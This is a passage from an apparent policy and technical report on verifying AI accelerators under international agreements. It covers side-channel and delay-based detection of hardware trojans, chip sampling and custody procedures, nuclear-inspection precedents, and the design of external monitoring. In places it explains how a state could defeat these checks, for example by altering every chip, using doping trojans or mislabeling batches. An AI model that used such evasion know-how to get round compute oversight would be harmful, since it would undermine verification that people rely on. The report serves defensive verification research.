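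If the state discloses its source, inspectors can avoid this difficulty. Chip designers routinely use software that proves whether a netlist does the same thing as the source it came from. Inspectors could use it to compare the extracted netlist with the disclosed source, then search the source for backdoors. An open design such as Caliptra would make this easier, because experts on both sides could study the source for years before anyone opened a chip. If the state refused to disclose anything, inspectors could still extract the circuit, but they would have to interpret it without the designer's help.

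## Detecting hidden circuits from power, emissions and timing

Inspectors can delayer only a few chips, so they need a way to apply what they learn to the thousands left running. A hidden circuit draws a little power, emits a little radiation and slows some signals. Engineers call such by-products of computation side channels. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal et al. proposed using them to check the chips that are not delayered.

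1. Take a few chips from a batch and record a side channel, such as power draw, while they run a fixed set of tests.
2. Delayer those chips to confirm that they contain no trojan.
3. Work out from the recordings what a clean chip looks like and how much clean chips differ.
4. Run the same tests on all the other chips and set aside any that fall outside that range.

The resulting profile describes the whole batch, unlike the electrical fingerprints that identify a single unit.

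### Separating a trojan from manufacturing variation

If inspectors record the power draw of chip i at time t in a test, the reading is

rᵢ(t) = s(t) + vᵢ(t) + n(t) + hᵢ(t)

Here s is the signal the design produces on an average chip, vᵢ is chip i's deviation from that average due to manufacturing variation, n is the measurement noise, and hᵢ is the hidden circuit's contribution, which is zero on a clean chip.

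The noise takes a new random value each time inspectors repeat the test. If they average K readings, its typical size falls by a factor of √K, so 10,000 readings reduce it a hundredfold. The other three terms stay the same in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce them. According to the University of New Mexico lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), Agrawal et al. therefore treated the task as finding the trojan's signal among the variation between chips.

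A hidden circuit can be distinguished from normal variation between chips because the two can affect power use in different patterns over time. A chip with leaky transistors draws more power throughout the test, while a hidden counter might add a small amount every sixteenth clock cycle. Analysts measure how clean chips usually differ, remove those patterns from the reading and examine what remains.

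Agrawal et al. looked for trojans in simulated power readings from encryption circuits, with manufacturing variation of up to 7.5 percent. They reported finding trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the surrounding circuit. They warned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, far fewer than the 80 billion in an H100, would require engineers to design chips differently.

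### Measuring delays

Timing depends less on chip size. Between one clock tick and the next, a signal travels along a chain of gates called a path. An extra gate lengthens the path by the same amount in a large chip as in a small one.

In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption chip and 800 copies with trojans, again with up to 7.5 percent variation. They calculated 10,432 delays for each chip, condensed them into a few numbers, and flagged any chip that fell far outside the range of the clean ones.

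Jin and Makris's method caught every trojan that compared two signals and changed one of them, although these trojans had only four gates. Changing a signal requires inserting a gate into its path, which delays the signal. The method caught only 36 percent of the hidden counters, which were six times as large, because a circuit that only reads a signal barely slows it. A trojan that pauses a usage counter would probably have to insert a gate, so it should be among the easier ones to find. However, Jin and Makris tested no clean chips beyond the 990 that defined the normal range, so their experiment doesn't show how often clean chips would fail.

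### Detecting a dormant trojan by radio

A trojan's payload does nothing until someone triggers it, but the trigger circuit must keep monitoring the chip's data, and its gates switch as the data changes. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, looked for this activity by aiming a 3-gigahertz radio wave at a running chip and recording the reflection, or backscatter. A gate reflects the wave slightly differently when its output changes, so the reflection varies in step with the clock. The team measured the strength of this variation at 35 multiples of the clock frequency and divided each measurement by the one before it. These ratios hardly depend on the distance between the probe and the chip, which is difficult to reproduce exactly.

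The researchers used programmable chips, which let them load the same encryption circuit with and without a trojan. They learned the clean circuit's profile on one board and then took 720 readings on nine others. The method detected the dormant trojan in all 540 readings where it was present and gave no false alarms on the 180 clean readings.

Ordinary electromagnetic emissions worked much less well. They come from brief bursts of current when a gate switches, while the change in reflection lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, the emissions revealed 15 percent of the dormant trojans. To catch them all, the team had to accept false alarms on half the clean readings.

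Detection depended mostly on the size of the trigger. One trojan's trigger checked for a 128-bit value and was 0.27 percent of the size of the encryption circuit. Detection was still reliable with a 64-bit trigger (0.15 percent), but accuracy fell sharply with a 32-bit trigger (0.08 percent). Moving the trigger away from the signals it monitors made the trojan easier to detect, because the trigger needed longer wires. Shrinking the payload made no noticeable difference.

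*A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to 100 boards without giving the software a clean example. The software grouped boards with similar reflections, so that an inspector could open one chip from each group and apply the result to the others. In every trial, it separated the clean boards from those with trojans.

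| Side channel | Hardware | Trojan's size relative to the circuit | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays (Jin and Makris) | Simulated chips | 0.13%, alters a signal | 100% | Not reported |
| Delays (Jin and Makris) | Simulated chips | 0.76%, only listens | 36% | Not reported |
| Emissions (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) | Programmable chips | Dormant, 0.27% trigger | 15% | None |
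| Emissions (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) | Programmable chips | Same trojan, activated | 70% | None |
| Backscatter (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) | 10 programmable chips | Dormant, 0.27–0.28% trigger | 100% | None |
| Backscatter (Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) | 100 programmable chips | Dormant, trigger as small as 0.19% | 100% | None |

These perfect scores come from tests on few boards. Testing 100 boards without a mistake is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, or 3,000 mistakes among 100,000 declared chips. Krachenfels and colleagues argue that backscatter's coarse resolution limits it to detecting larger changes, and that it can't reliably detect dormant trojans without raising many false alarms.

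The 2020 paper states that the method should work at least as well on chips with fixed circuits, but its experiments don't test this. An accelerator's faster clock would also make the method harder to apply. The encryption circuit in the 2019 experiment ran at 20 megahertz, so 35 multiples of that frequency covered 700 megahertz. At 1.5 gigahertz, 35 multiples would cover more than 50 gigahertz, so inspectors would probably have to slow the clock.

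### Tests on manufactured chips

In a 2010 experiment described by UNM, Aarestad and colleagues used 45 chips made on a 65-nanometre process. Each chip had a grid of 4,000 cells in which the researchers could switch on an extra transistor to imitate a trojan's current. They measured the current at four supply points while the circuit was idle. A leaky chip draws more current at all four points, but a trojan draws mostly from the points closest to it, which shifts the balance among the four. The team detected more of the imitation trojans after correcting for differences in the resistance of each chip's supply wiring.

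Sensors inside the chip can measure emissions closer to their source. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) demonstrated an array of electromagnetic sensors on a manufactured 65-nanometre encryption chip. The array could detect and locate an active trojan without a clean chip for comparison. As with an on-chip impedance analyser, though, inspectors would have to trust the designer who built the sensors in.

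### A thousand gates in an accelerator

Suppose a state adds 1,000 simple gates, with four transistors each, to a chip like the H100. They would make up one in every 20 million transistors. If power were spread evenly across transistors, the added gates would use 35 microwatts of the chip's 700 watts. If the power use of unmodified chips typically differs by 5 percent, that variation is 35 watts, a million times what the added gates use.

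Inspectors could overcome measurement noise by averaging many readings. If each reading had a random error of 0.7 watts, averaging 40 billion of them would reduce the error to a tenth of the trojan's power. This would take 11 hours at a million readings a second, provided that the chip's temperature held perfectly steady. Averaging would not remove the 35 watts of variation between chips. Even if inspectors compared the average power of 100,000 clean chips with that of 100,000 suspect ones, the uncertainty would be about 0.16 watts, more than 4,000 times the trojan's power.

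Inspectors would do much better to measure a smaller part of the chip. A security block the size of Caliptra has about 24 million transistors at the H100's density.

| What inspectors measure | Trojan's share of the signal | 5 percent variation compared with the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chip | 0.000005% | 1,000,000 times as large |
| One of the 144 processing units | 0.0007% | 7,000 times as large |
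| The security block | 0.017% | 300 times as large |
| 20,000 active gates in the block | 5% | The same size |

At 0.017 percent, the trojan would be within the range that Agrawal et al. reported detecting in simulation, but only about a ninth the size of the smallest trigger that backscatter reliably detected in the 2019 experiment. Inspectors could increase the trojan's share further by testing one function of the block at a time, such as the usage counter. That would help only if the hidden gates switched during the test.

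Measuring the block alone is difficult because it shares a die with everything else. Inspectors could take readings while the chip is starting up, when the block is working and most of the arithmetic units are idle. Idle transistors still leak current, but inspectors can cancel much of that by running the block at two clock speeds. The chip's power is roughly

P = E × N × f + I × V

where N is the number of gates that switch per clock cycle, E is the energy each one uses, f is the clock speed, I is the leakage current and V is the voltage. Subtracting a reading at speed f₁ from one at f₂ leaves E × N × (f₂ − f₁), with no leakage term. The leakage must not change between the two readings, however. If the idle chip leaked 50 watts, a drift of just 0.1 percent would be 50 milliwatts, over 1,000 times the hidden gates' power. Inspectors would have to alternate rapidly between the two speeds.

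A probe held over the block would pick up less from the rest of the chip. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) used a probe 1.5 millimetres wide in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, which would cover about seven times the area of a Caliptra block. An agreement could also require a separate power connection for the block. Aarestad and colleagues' grid covered about 0.2 square millimetres, nearly the size of Caliptra, and their imitation trojans used roughly 7 to 56 microwatts, a range that includes the 35 microwatts in this example. But a dishonest designer could power the hidden gates from the main supply instead, leaving only their small effect on the block's own signals.

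Smaller trojans would escape even these measurements. Dubrova and colleagues judge that a trojan made by altering the doping of a few transistors changes the side channels too little to detect. Exchanging a few cells would probably also go undetected, unless the cells lie on a path whose delay inspectors can measure.

### When every chip carries the trojan

The procedure that Agrawal et al. proposed requires reference chips that inspectors know to be clean, which engineers call golden chips. If the state puts the same trojan in every chip, the average reading of the reference chips is s + h instead of s, where s is the normal signal and h is the trojan's contribution. When inspectors subtract this average from the reading of any other chip, h cancels out and only variation and noise remain, so every chip passes.

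Sorting chips into groups has the same weakness, because chips that all contain the trojan form a single group, just as clean chips would. Nguyen and colleagues would still open one chip, which would expose a trojan added by a dishonest fab but not necessarily one that the designer had put in the layout.

A state that designs its own chips would probably alter all of them, since one set of masks is cheaper than two and no chip would then differ from the rest. American inspectors might get clean H100s from Nvidia to compare with those in China, but no outsider could supply a clean Ascend. Inspectors could ask another foundry to make the security block from the disclosed design, but its chips would differ from SMIC's in so many other ways that inspectors couldn't pick out a small trojan.

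Side-channel comparison is still useful in this situation because it can show that the unopened chips resemble the opened ones. If engineers have imaged one Ascend and understood its security block, they could extend their findings to chips with matching measurements, at least for changes large enough to affect those measurements. Comparison would also make it riskier for the state to put clean chips where inspectors are likely to take samples and altered ones elsewhere. Some differences between chips would have innocent explanations. Ascend 910Cs with TSMC dies would almost certainly produce different measurements from those with SMIC dies, so inspectors would have to open at least one of each.

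### Methods that need no reference chip

One alternative is to compare parts of the same chip that should be identical. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) explains that this "self-referencing" removes the need for a clean chip and reduces the effect of variation between dies. For example, if a die's transistors are all slightly fast, the extra speed affects both parts and cancels out in the comparison.

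An accelerator's many copies of the same processing unit seem to suit it to self-referencing, but variation within the die remains, and a unit's position also matters, as Alpay and Başaran's timings of the L40 showed. A trojan repeated in every unit would cancel out in the comparison, and a chip normally has only one security block, so there is nothing to compare it to. Self-referencing would be more useful with the design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks over the die, since it might reveal tampering if a state had altered only some of them.

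Inspectors can instead compare the chip with a simulation. If the state has disclosed the design of its security block, they can use it to calculate s. They can then average readings from many chips, which reduces random variation but preserves the effect of a trojan in every chip. UNM describes a 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues that does this with delays. One extra gate on a 20-gate path adds about 5 percent to the path's delay. If that delay varies randomly by 5 percent from chip to chip, averaging 100 chips reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 percent, well below the effect of the extra gate.

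This works only if the simulated delays are accurate to within a few percent, and a fab's chips may all be faster or slower than its models predict. *LASCA* (2020) uses machine learning to adjust the predicted delays to match real chips. A small trojan should still stand out after this correction, because the correction is fitted to thousands of paths and the trojan affects only a few. Power is harder to simulate accurately enough, because inspectors would have to predict the block's consumption to within about 0.01 percent to notice the 1,000 gates.

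Inspectors would also need a way to measure the delays. The circuit that Ismari and colleagues built into their chips had a resolution of about 25 picoseconds, probably longer than a single gate takes to switch in a current accelerator. Inspectors could do without a special circuit by raising the clock speed until a path fails, but the chip would have to let them control its clock precisely. If the trojan is in the disclosed design, the simulated delays will include its effect and match the measured ones.

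A more ambitious approach is to calculate the properties of every gate from a large set of power or delay measurements. *Quantitative Intellectual Property Protection Using Physical-Level Characterization* (Wei et al., 2013) notes that this takes about as many measurements as there are gates, which engineers consider infeasible for designs with millions of them. Repeating the measurements on every chip would be a large job even for the security block alone, which has about 1.2 million cells.

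Tahghigh and Salmani try to detect trojans without a reference chip or a simulation. They record a chip's electromagnetic emissions over many runs and analyse them in time windows of different lengths. In a clean encryption circuit, the complexity of the steady part of the signal varied with the window length and from run to run. When a trojan constantly leaked the key, the complexity stayed near the maximum their model allowed. They tested only one kind of programmable chip and two trojans, both permanently active, and they report trends but no detection or false-alarm rates. They did not test trojans that wait for a trigger, such as one that pauses a counter after receiving a 64-bit number.

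No one appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a data center accelerator. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi on detecting trojans in AI accelerators from their power use, but "AI accelerator" can also mean a chip far smaller than an H100. Researchers can't add gates to a finished H100, so a full test would need a purpose-built chip with trojans that they could switch on and off, like those of Aarestad and colleagues. They could start by measuring how much the security blocks of a few hundred ordinary accelerators differ in power and timing. That would replace the 5 percent assumed here with a measured figure and show how large a trojan must be for inspectors to notice it.

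## Choosing, guarding and examining a sample

Inspectors have to infer the condition of the whole declared stock from the few chips they can delayer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors review chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. The inference fails if the state can predict which chips inspectors will choose, or can swap one before it reaches the laboratory.

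### How many chips to draw

Let f be the share of declared chips that are bad, n the number that inspectors draw, and d the chance that one examination recognises a bad chip. Each draw exposes the cheat with probability f × d, so the chance of catching at least one bad chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose a state has altered 1 percent of 100,000 chips. If the examination always detects an altered chip, each draw has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, and 299 draws in a row have just under a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. Inspectors therefore need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the examination detects an altered chip only half the time, they need to examine about 600.

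| Altered chips among 100,000 | Draws for a 95 percent chance, if the examination always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The size of the stock hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to sample. If a state altered 1 percent of a million chips, 300 draws would still be enough. A state that alters fewer chips is harder to catch, but it also gains less. A hundred H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to complete 10^24 operations, even if they were used for nothing else.

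The figure of 600 assumes that examinations fail independently, as they might if dust sometimes hid the altered spot. But a method might instead work on only half of all trojan designs. If the state had chosen one of the others, every examination would fail. The overall chance of detection would therefore never exceed 50 percent, however many chips inspectors opened.

### Altered masks and altered batches

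If the trojan is in the masks that the fab uses for every chip, f is 1. Inspectors would then need only one chip if their method could detect the trojan, though they would open a few in case delayering goes wrong. Opening even 10,000 chips wouldn't help if the method couldn't detect it, so inspectors should spend their budget on examining a handful of chips thoroughly, for example by imaging the doping as well as the wiring.

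A state could also make a second set of masks and use it for only some of its wafers. Suppose the 100,000 chips come from 100 batches of 1,000, and one whole batch is altered. Inspectors drawing at random from the full register would still need about 300 chips, but if they took one chip from each batch, their sample of 100 would be certain to include an altered one. The state could instead alter ten chips in every batch, which would reduce the chance that this sample includes an altered chip to 63 percent. To do that, it would have to change masks repeatedly during production, which inspectors in the fab might notice. Inspectors would also need their own record of which batch each chip came from, because the state could mislabel the chips.

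Missing chips can undermine any sample. If the state may excuse 1 percent of its chips as broken, lost or in transit, it can excuse the ones it altered. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample from the register, not from the chips on display, and count a chip as failed if the state can't produce it.

### From the rack to the laboratory

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines inspections in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the data center operator provides access, and the inspectors check the chips for tampering. Visits would often be at random times and on short notice. The following procedure adds precautions at each stage against swapping chips.

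1. Inspectors arrive with little warning, and from then on no accelerator may leave the site. Some nuclear agreements let inspectors in on two hours' notice, but even that could be too long. If each swap took ten minutes, 100 technicians could replace 1,000 altered chips in under two hours. Cameras already in the hall would record them.
2. The two sides draw the sample together. Each picks a long secret number and gives the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers, and an agreed formula turns them into a list of chips. The state can't predict the list, and inspectors can't steer it towards chips that they want to study for other reasons.
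3. Inspectors test each chip's electrical fingerprint in the rack. If the state had put in a clean spare before they arrived, its fingerprint would not match the enrolment record.
4. Technicians remove the chip while inspectors watch, and both sides immediately seal it in a container. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident seals for nuclear material the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection.
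5. Guards from both sides stay with the container. Seals alone would not be enough. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, assume that a state with private access to equipment could defeat most seals and locks without leaving a trace.
6. At the laboratory, the two sides check the seals, repeat the fingerprint test and delayer the chip together. The state then can't switch the die, and inspectors can't plant evidence. They also keep a second chip from the same batch under both sides' seals in case of a dispute.

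After inspectors destroy a chip, they should remove its key from the register. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the key could use it to make the chip appear to still exist.

### Costs and secrets

At the H100's 2025 price, 300 chips would cost about $9.3 million, or 0.3 percent of the value of a stock of 100,000. The examinations would be harder to arrange. Imaging only the security blocks, at under three hours each, would take one microscope about five weeks, not counting the time to prepare the layers. Imaging the whole dies would take it about 300 years. Software would also flag some 22,500 ordinary cells in the 300 blocks if it had the same false-alarm rate as in Dorschel and colleagues' test on a 28-nanometre chip. An analyst who spent a minute on each flagged cell would need 375 hours.

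Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting AI hardware, including interruptions to data centers, would be lower than or similar to what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. He assumed that the rules would cover only AI development that needs large amounts of computing power.

The state may care more about keeping its designs secret than about the price of the chips. To protect the designs, inspectors could image only the security block and its connections. They could also leave the images in a locked room, where a computer would compare them with the layout file and report only the locations of any mismatches, but both sides would then have to trust that computer.

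Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. If the inspected state restricts access to protect them, more doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more intrusive inspections. He proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, though he accepts that some information will always leak.

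### When the result is unclear

A single alarm is weak evidence of cheating if the examination wrongly flags 1 percent of clean chips. A sample of 300 chips from an honest state would then produce at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time, which is as often as a flawless examination would raise an alarm against a state that had altered 1 percent of its chips.

Inspectors could require a second, independent method to confirm each alarm. If it had the same error rate as the first, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sample would fall to about 3 percent. But if each method recognised an altered chip only half the time, both would recognise it a quarter of the time, and inspectors would need to draw about 1,200 chips instead of 600.

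After an alarm, inspectors can also sample more chips. Sealing the rest of the suspect chip's batch and opening another 29 chips from it would give them a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one if a tenth of the batch is altered. Finding the same unexplained circuit in several chips would rule out dust or damage. The designer might still offer an innocent explanation, and inspectors could then ask for design records from before the dispute.

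Such requests have sometimes worked in nuclear inspections. Baker recounts that Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that some material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, while the shipping documents said it was for filtering acid. The agency can also carry out special inspections, but it rarely does, because states expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. A chip agreement could avoid this problem by making further sampling automatic after any confirmed mismatch, so that inspectors could continue without accusing anyone.

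Measurements alone can't settle how much doubt is acceptable, so someone must decide. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

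### Equipment that the other side could have altered

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their instruments. They may need to measure the radiation from a warhead, but its owner won't let them bring in a detector that might record the design. So the owner builds the detector or examines it first, and could tamper with it.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes authentication, in which inspectors make sure the equipment reports accurately, from certification, in which the inspected state makes sure it won't reveal secrets. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the certificates used to verify a chip's key. Each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment in private.

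Under one proposal, the two sides design the equipment together and make several copies, which the inspected state certifies. Inspectors then pick one copy at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to dismantle. Suppose the state alters five of ten copies and inspectors take one home. There is a 28 percent chance that they will use an altered copy and take home a clean one, but a 50 percent chance that they will take home an altered one. The method works only if the inspectors' laboratory can recognise the alteration and both sides guard the copies throughout. MacArthur and colleagues caution that the practical side of random selection is poorly understood.

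New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days before an inspection, and the host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while an inspector watched. The host also stored it between visits. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the storage containers could carry the inspectors' own locks and seals, and nobody could access the equipment unless both sides were present. START I, an earlier treaty, was more generous to the host. According to its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, inspectors had to deliver one of each item of radiation equipment, except the calibration source, for the other side to buy or examine.

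New START expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says negotiations on new limits have not begun.

### Electronics simple enough to inspect

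A future treaty that covered the warheads themselves would need measurements that reveal more. Engineers have therefore designed information barriers, which process the sensitive data internally. Inspectors see only a result, such as a green or red light, so the barrier also hides any evidence that the result is false.

In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) considered equipment that Russia was to build for American monitoring of a plutonium store at Mayak. They worried about a "hidden switch", software or hardware that would make the equipment pass a false item on receiving a signal. Testing the equipment with known radioactive sources would not reveal the switch unless the host supplied the signal. They recommended complete documentation, simple parts with no unnecessary functions, and private examination of randomly selected units. If inspectors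 couldn't establish that the equipment was credible, they added, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the plutonium.

According to Glaser's *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018), almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, tried building one around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in many home computers in the 1980s. It has about 4,200 transistors, and its 8-micrometre features are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Its designers also had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections, because nobody expected the chip to be used in them. This is a reason to trust the original designers, but someone could still make a counterfeit 6502 today, so inspectors would need to open some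 of the chips.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) use a barrier with no processor. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might reveal secrets. Kowitt and colleagues argue that current techniques can't rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors with features of about 50 nanometres. Puschner and colleagues' blind test at 28 nanometres suggests this may be too pessimistic when inspectors can destroy the chip and trust its layout file. But delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can't use it to check the unit they are about to use.

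### Testing with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues developed a way for inspectors to test equipment that the host has held. Before handing the equipment over, the inspectors run it with many random settings, a technique that software engineers call fuzz testing, and record the results. They keep the settings secret and repeat the sequence when they get the equipment back.

The researchers tried this with a gamma-ray detector and a caesium source. Radioactive decay is random, so no two readings are identical. They compared the number of gamma rays in each of 1,024 energy channels, using

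D = (1 / 1,024) × sum of (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

where p and p′ are the counts in one channel before and after. D is about 1 if the differences are due to chance and larger if something else has changed.

In one simulated attack, the host expects an inspection between 2 and 3 pm. Its hidden code duplicates 10 percent of the detected gamma rays during that hour, so the host can remove 10 percent of a warhead's nuclear material without changing the count. The researchers took 100 readings of 30 seconds each, with the equipment's clock set to random times between 1 and 4 pm. 38 readings exceeded the alarm threshold of 2 with the hidden code installed, and none did without it.

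Another attack adjusted the count whenever it differed from the expected total. Random detector settings also changed the total, which triggered the attack's code, and 70 of the 100 readings raised an alarm. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector drifted between runs. The clean equipment still gave one false alarm.

The method found the time-dependent code because the attack lasted for a third of the range tested. If it had lasted one minute, 100 readings would have had only about an even chance of catching it. Vavrek and colleagues also note that code triggered only by weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would never react to a caesium source.

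### X-raying missile canisters at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which workers assembled at a plant in Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Soviet Union could therefore have shipped an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. But the SS-20's second stage was shorter, at 2.87 metres compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's.

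Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock, though they couldn't go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it with an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister at random and have it opened. If the plant had shipped 100 missiles in a year and five were SS-20s, eight openings would have had only a 35 percent chance of finding at least one. The openings were therefore most useful as a check on the scans.

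In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's data storage, safety procedures and operating rules. On March 1 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for more than a week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when the Soviets then decided to move the railcar out unscanned, the American commander asked them to open the canister, and they did. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that still let the scanner do its job, and it was working by the end of March.

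Under a chip agreement, inspectors could likewise scan many accelerator packages quickly with X-rays and delayer a small random sample for thorough examination. The parties could also agree in advance that a disputed chip stays under joint guard and that inspectors may use another method if the state blocks the usual one.

### What carries over to accelerators

Inspectors could apply the nuclear procedures most directly to the equipment they bring to a data center, such as host computers and impedance analysers. The state will want to examine this equipment before it is connected to servers that hold confidential models. Inspectors could let the state choose some copies at random to dismantle, then use random settings to test whether it had tampered with the rest. They would have a clean record of this equipment from before the handover, which they lack for an accelerator that the state designed.

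The preference for simple parts is harder to apply to AI chips. A nuclear inspector's detector is separate from the warhead, so the two sides can make it as simple as they like. A chip with governance functions measures itself, and its designers made it complicated for other reasons. Even a security block the size of Caliptra has about 24 million transistors, more than 5,000 times as many as a 6502. Inspectors could still use old or simple electronics outside the chip, such as in a device that records a server's power draw.

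Nuclear inspectors sometimes plan to compare warheads with a "golden copy", a warhead picked at random from those the state has deployed. They accept it as genuine because a state needs its deployed weapons to be real. An accelerator picked at random could still have a usage counter that miscounts, because the state needs only the chip's arithmetic to be correct.

Chip inspectors could take samples apart, which gives them an advantage over warhead inspectors. A fab makes thousands of copies of the same chip, so a state can give up a few hundred of them, whereas no state would let a rival dismantle a warhead to study its design.

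## Monitoring that does not depend on honest chips

Fingerprints, imaging and side-channel tests aim to show that a declared chip is genuine and unaltered. Inspectors could instead assume that the chip may be counterfeit or modified and check its work from outside. They would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, measure the electricity the chips use, and repeat some of the declared work on other equipment.

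Researchers disagree about how much trusted hardware this monitoring needs. Some want to build a security device that both rivals would trust and attach it to every accelerator. Others think rivals will never trust the same chip, and want a system in which each side relies only on its own chips.

### The dispute over mutually trusted chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device of the first kind, or "flexHEG", in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The device has two main parts. A guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure shows evidence of tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the accelerator, for example by discharging a capacitor through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes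 both parts in detail.

In the most secure version, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through an "Interlock" that the guarantee processor can read, so a trojan in the accelerator can't falsify the record of what went in and out. Engineers might fit an Interlock to existing servers by replacing the network card. The guarantee processor must still be free of tampering, so Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, so that two could outvote a compromised one.

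The best argument for building monitoring into the hardware is that built-in monitoring can show directly which code and data a chip is using. Baker and colleagues point out that outside monitors have to infer this, which leaves room for error and evasion. Built-in hardware can also stop a chip from working unless it regularly receives permission, even at a secret site where inspectors have no monitors.

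*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that researchers should largely give up on trying to build processors that two rival states both trust. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the doping trojans and the three decades that nuclear researchers have spent trying to build jointly trusted electronics. Under Cankaya's rules, each side would distrust any chip not made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it.

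Another objection is the time deployment would take. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in frontier AI development. They expect retrofitted devices to be faster, but concede that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

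Supporters of trusted hardware can reply that outside monitoring works only where inspectors have installed it. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a state could build data centers the inspectors didn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but treated the problem as outside the design's scope.

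For declared sites, both proposals monitor the data going in and out, and neither requires trusting the accelerator. They differ in whether both sides must trust the same monitoring device.

### How Cankaya's design works

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya would isolate each group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators so that it could communicate with the outside only through a tapped optical fibre. If a user sent a question to a language model running on one of these groups, the tap would copy it.

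1. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data going in or out, without interpreting the contents. The question and the model's answer are somewhere in those batches.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the inspected state an identical copy, so the state can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking its secrets.
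3. The state keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of data contains.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random. The state feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data center.
5. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers. The state trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
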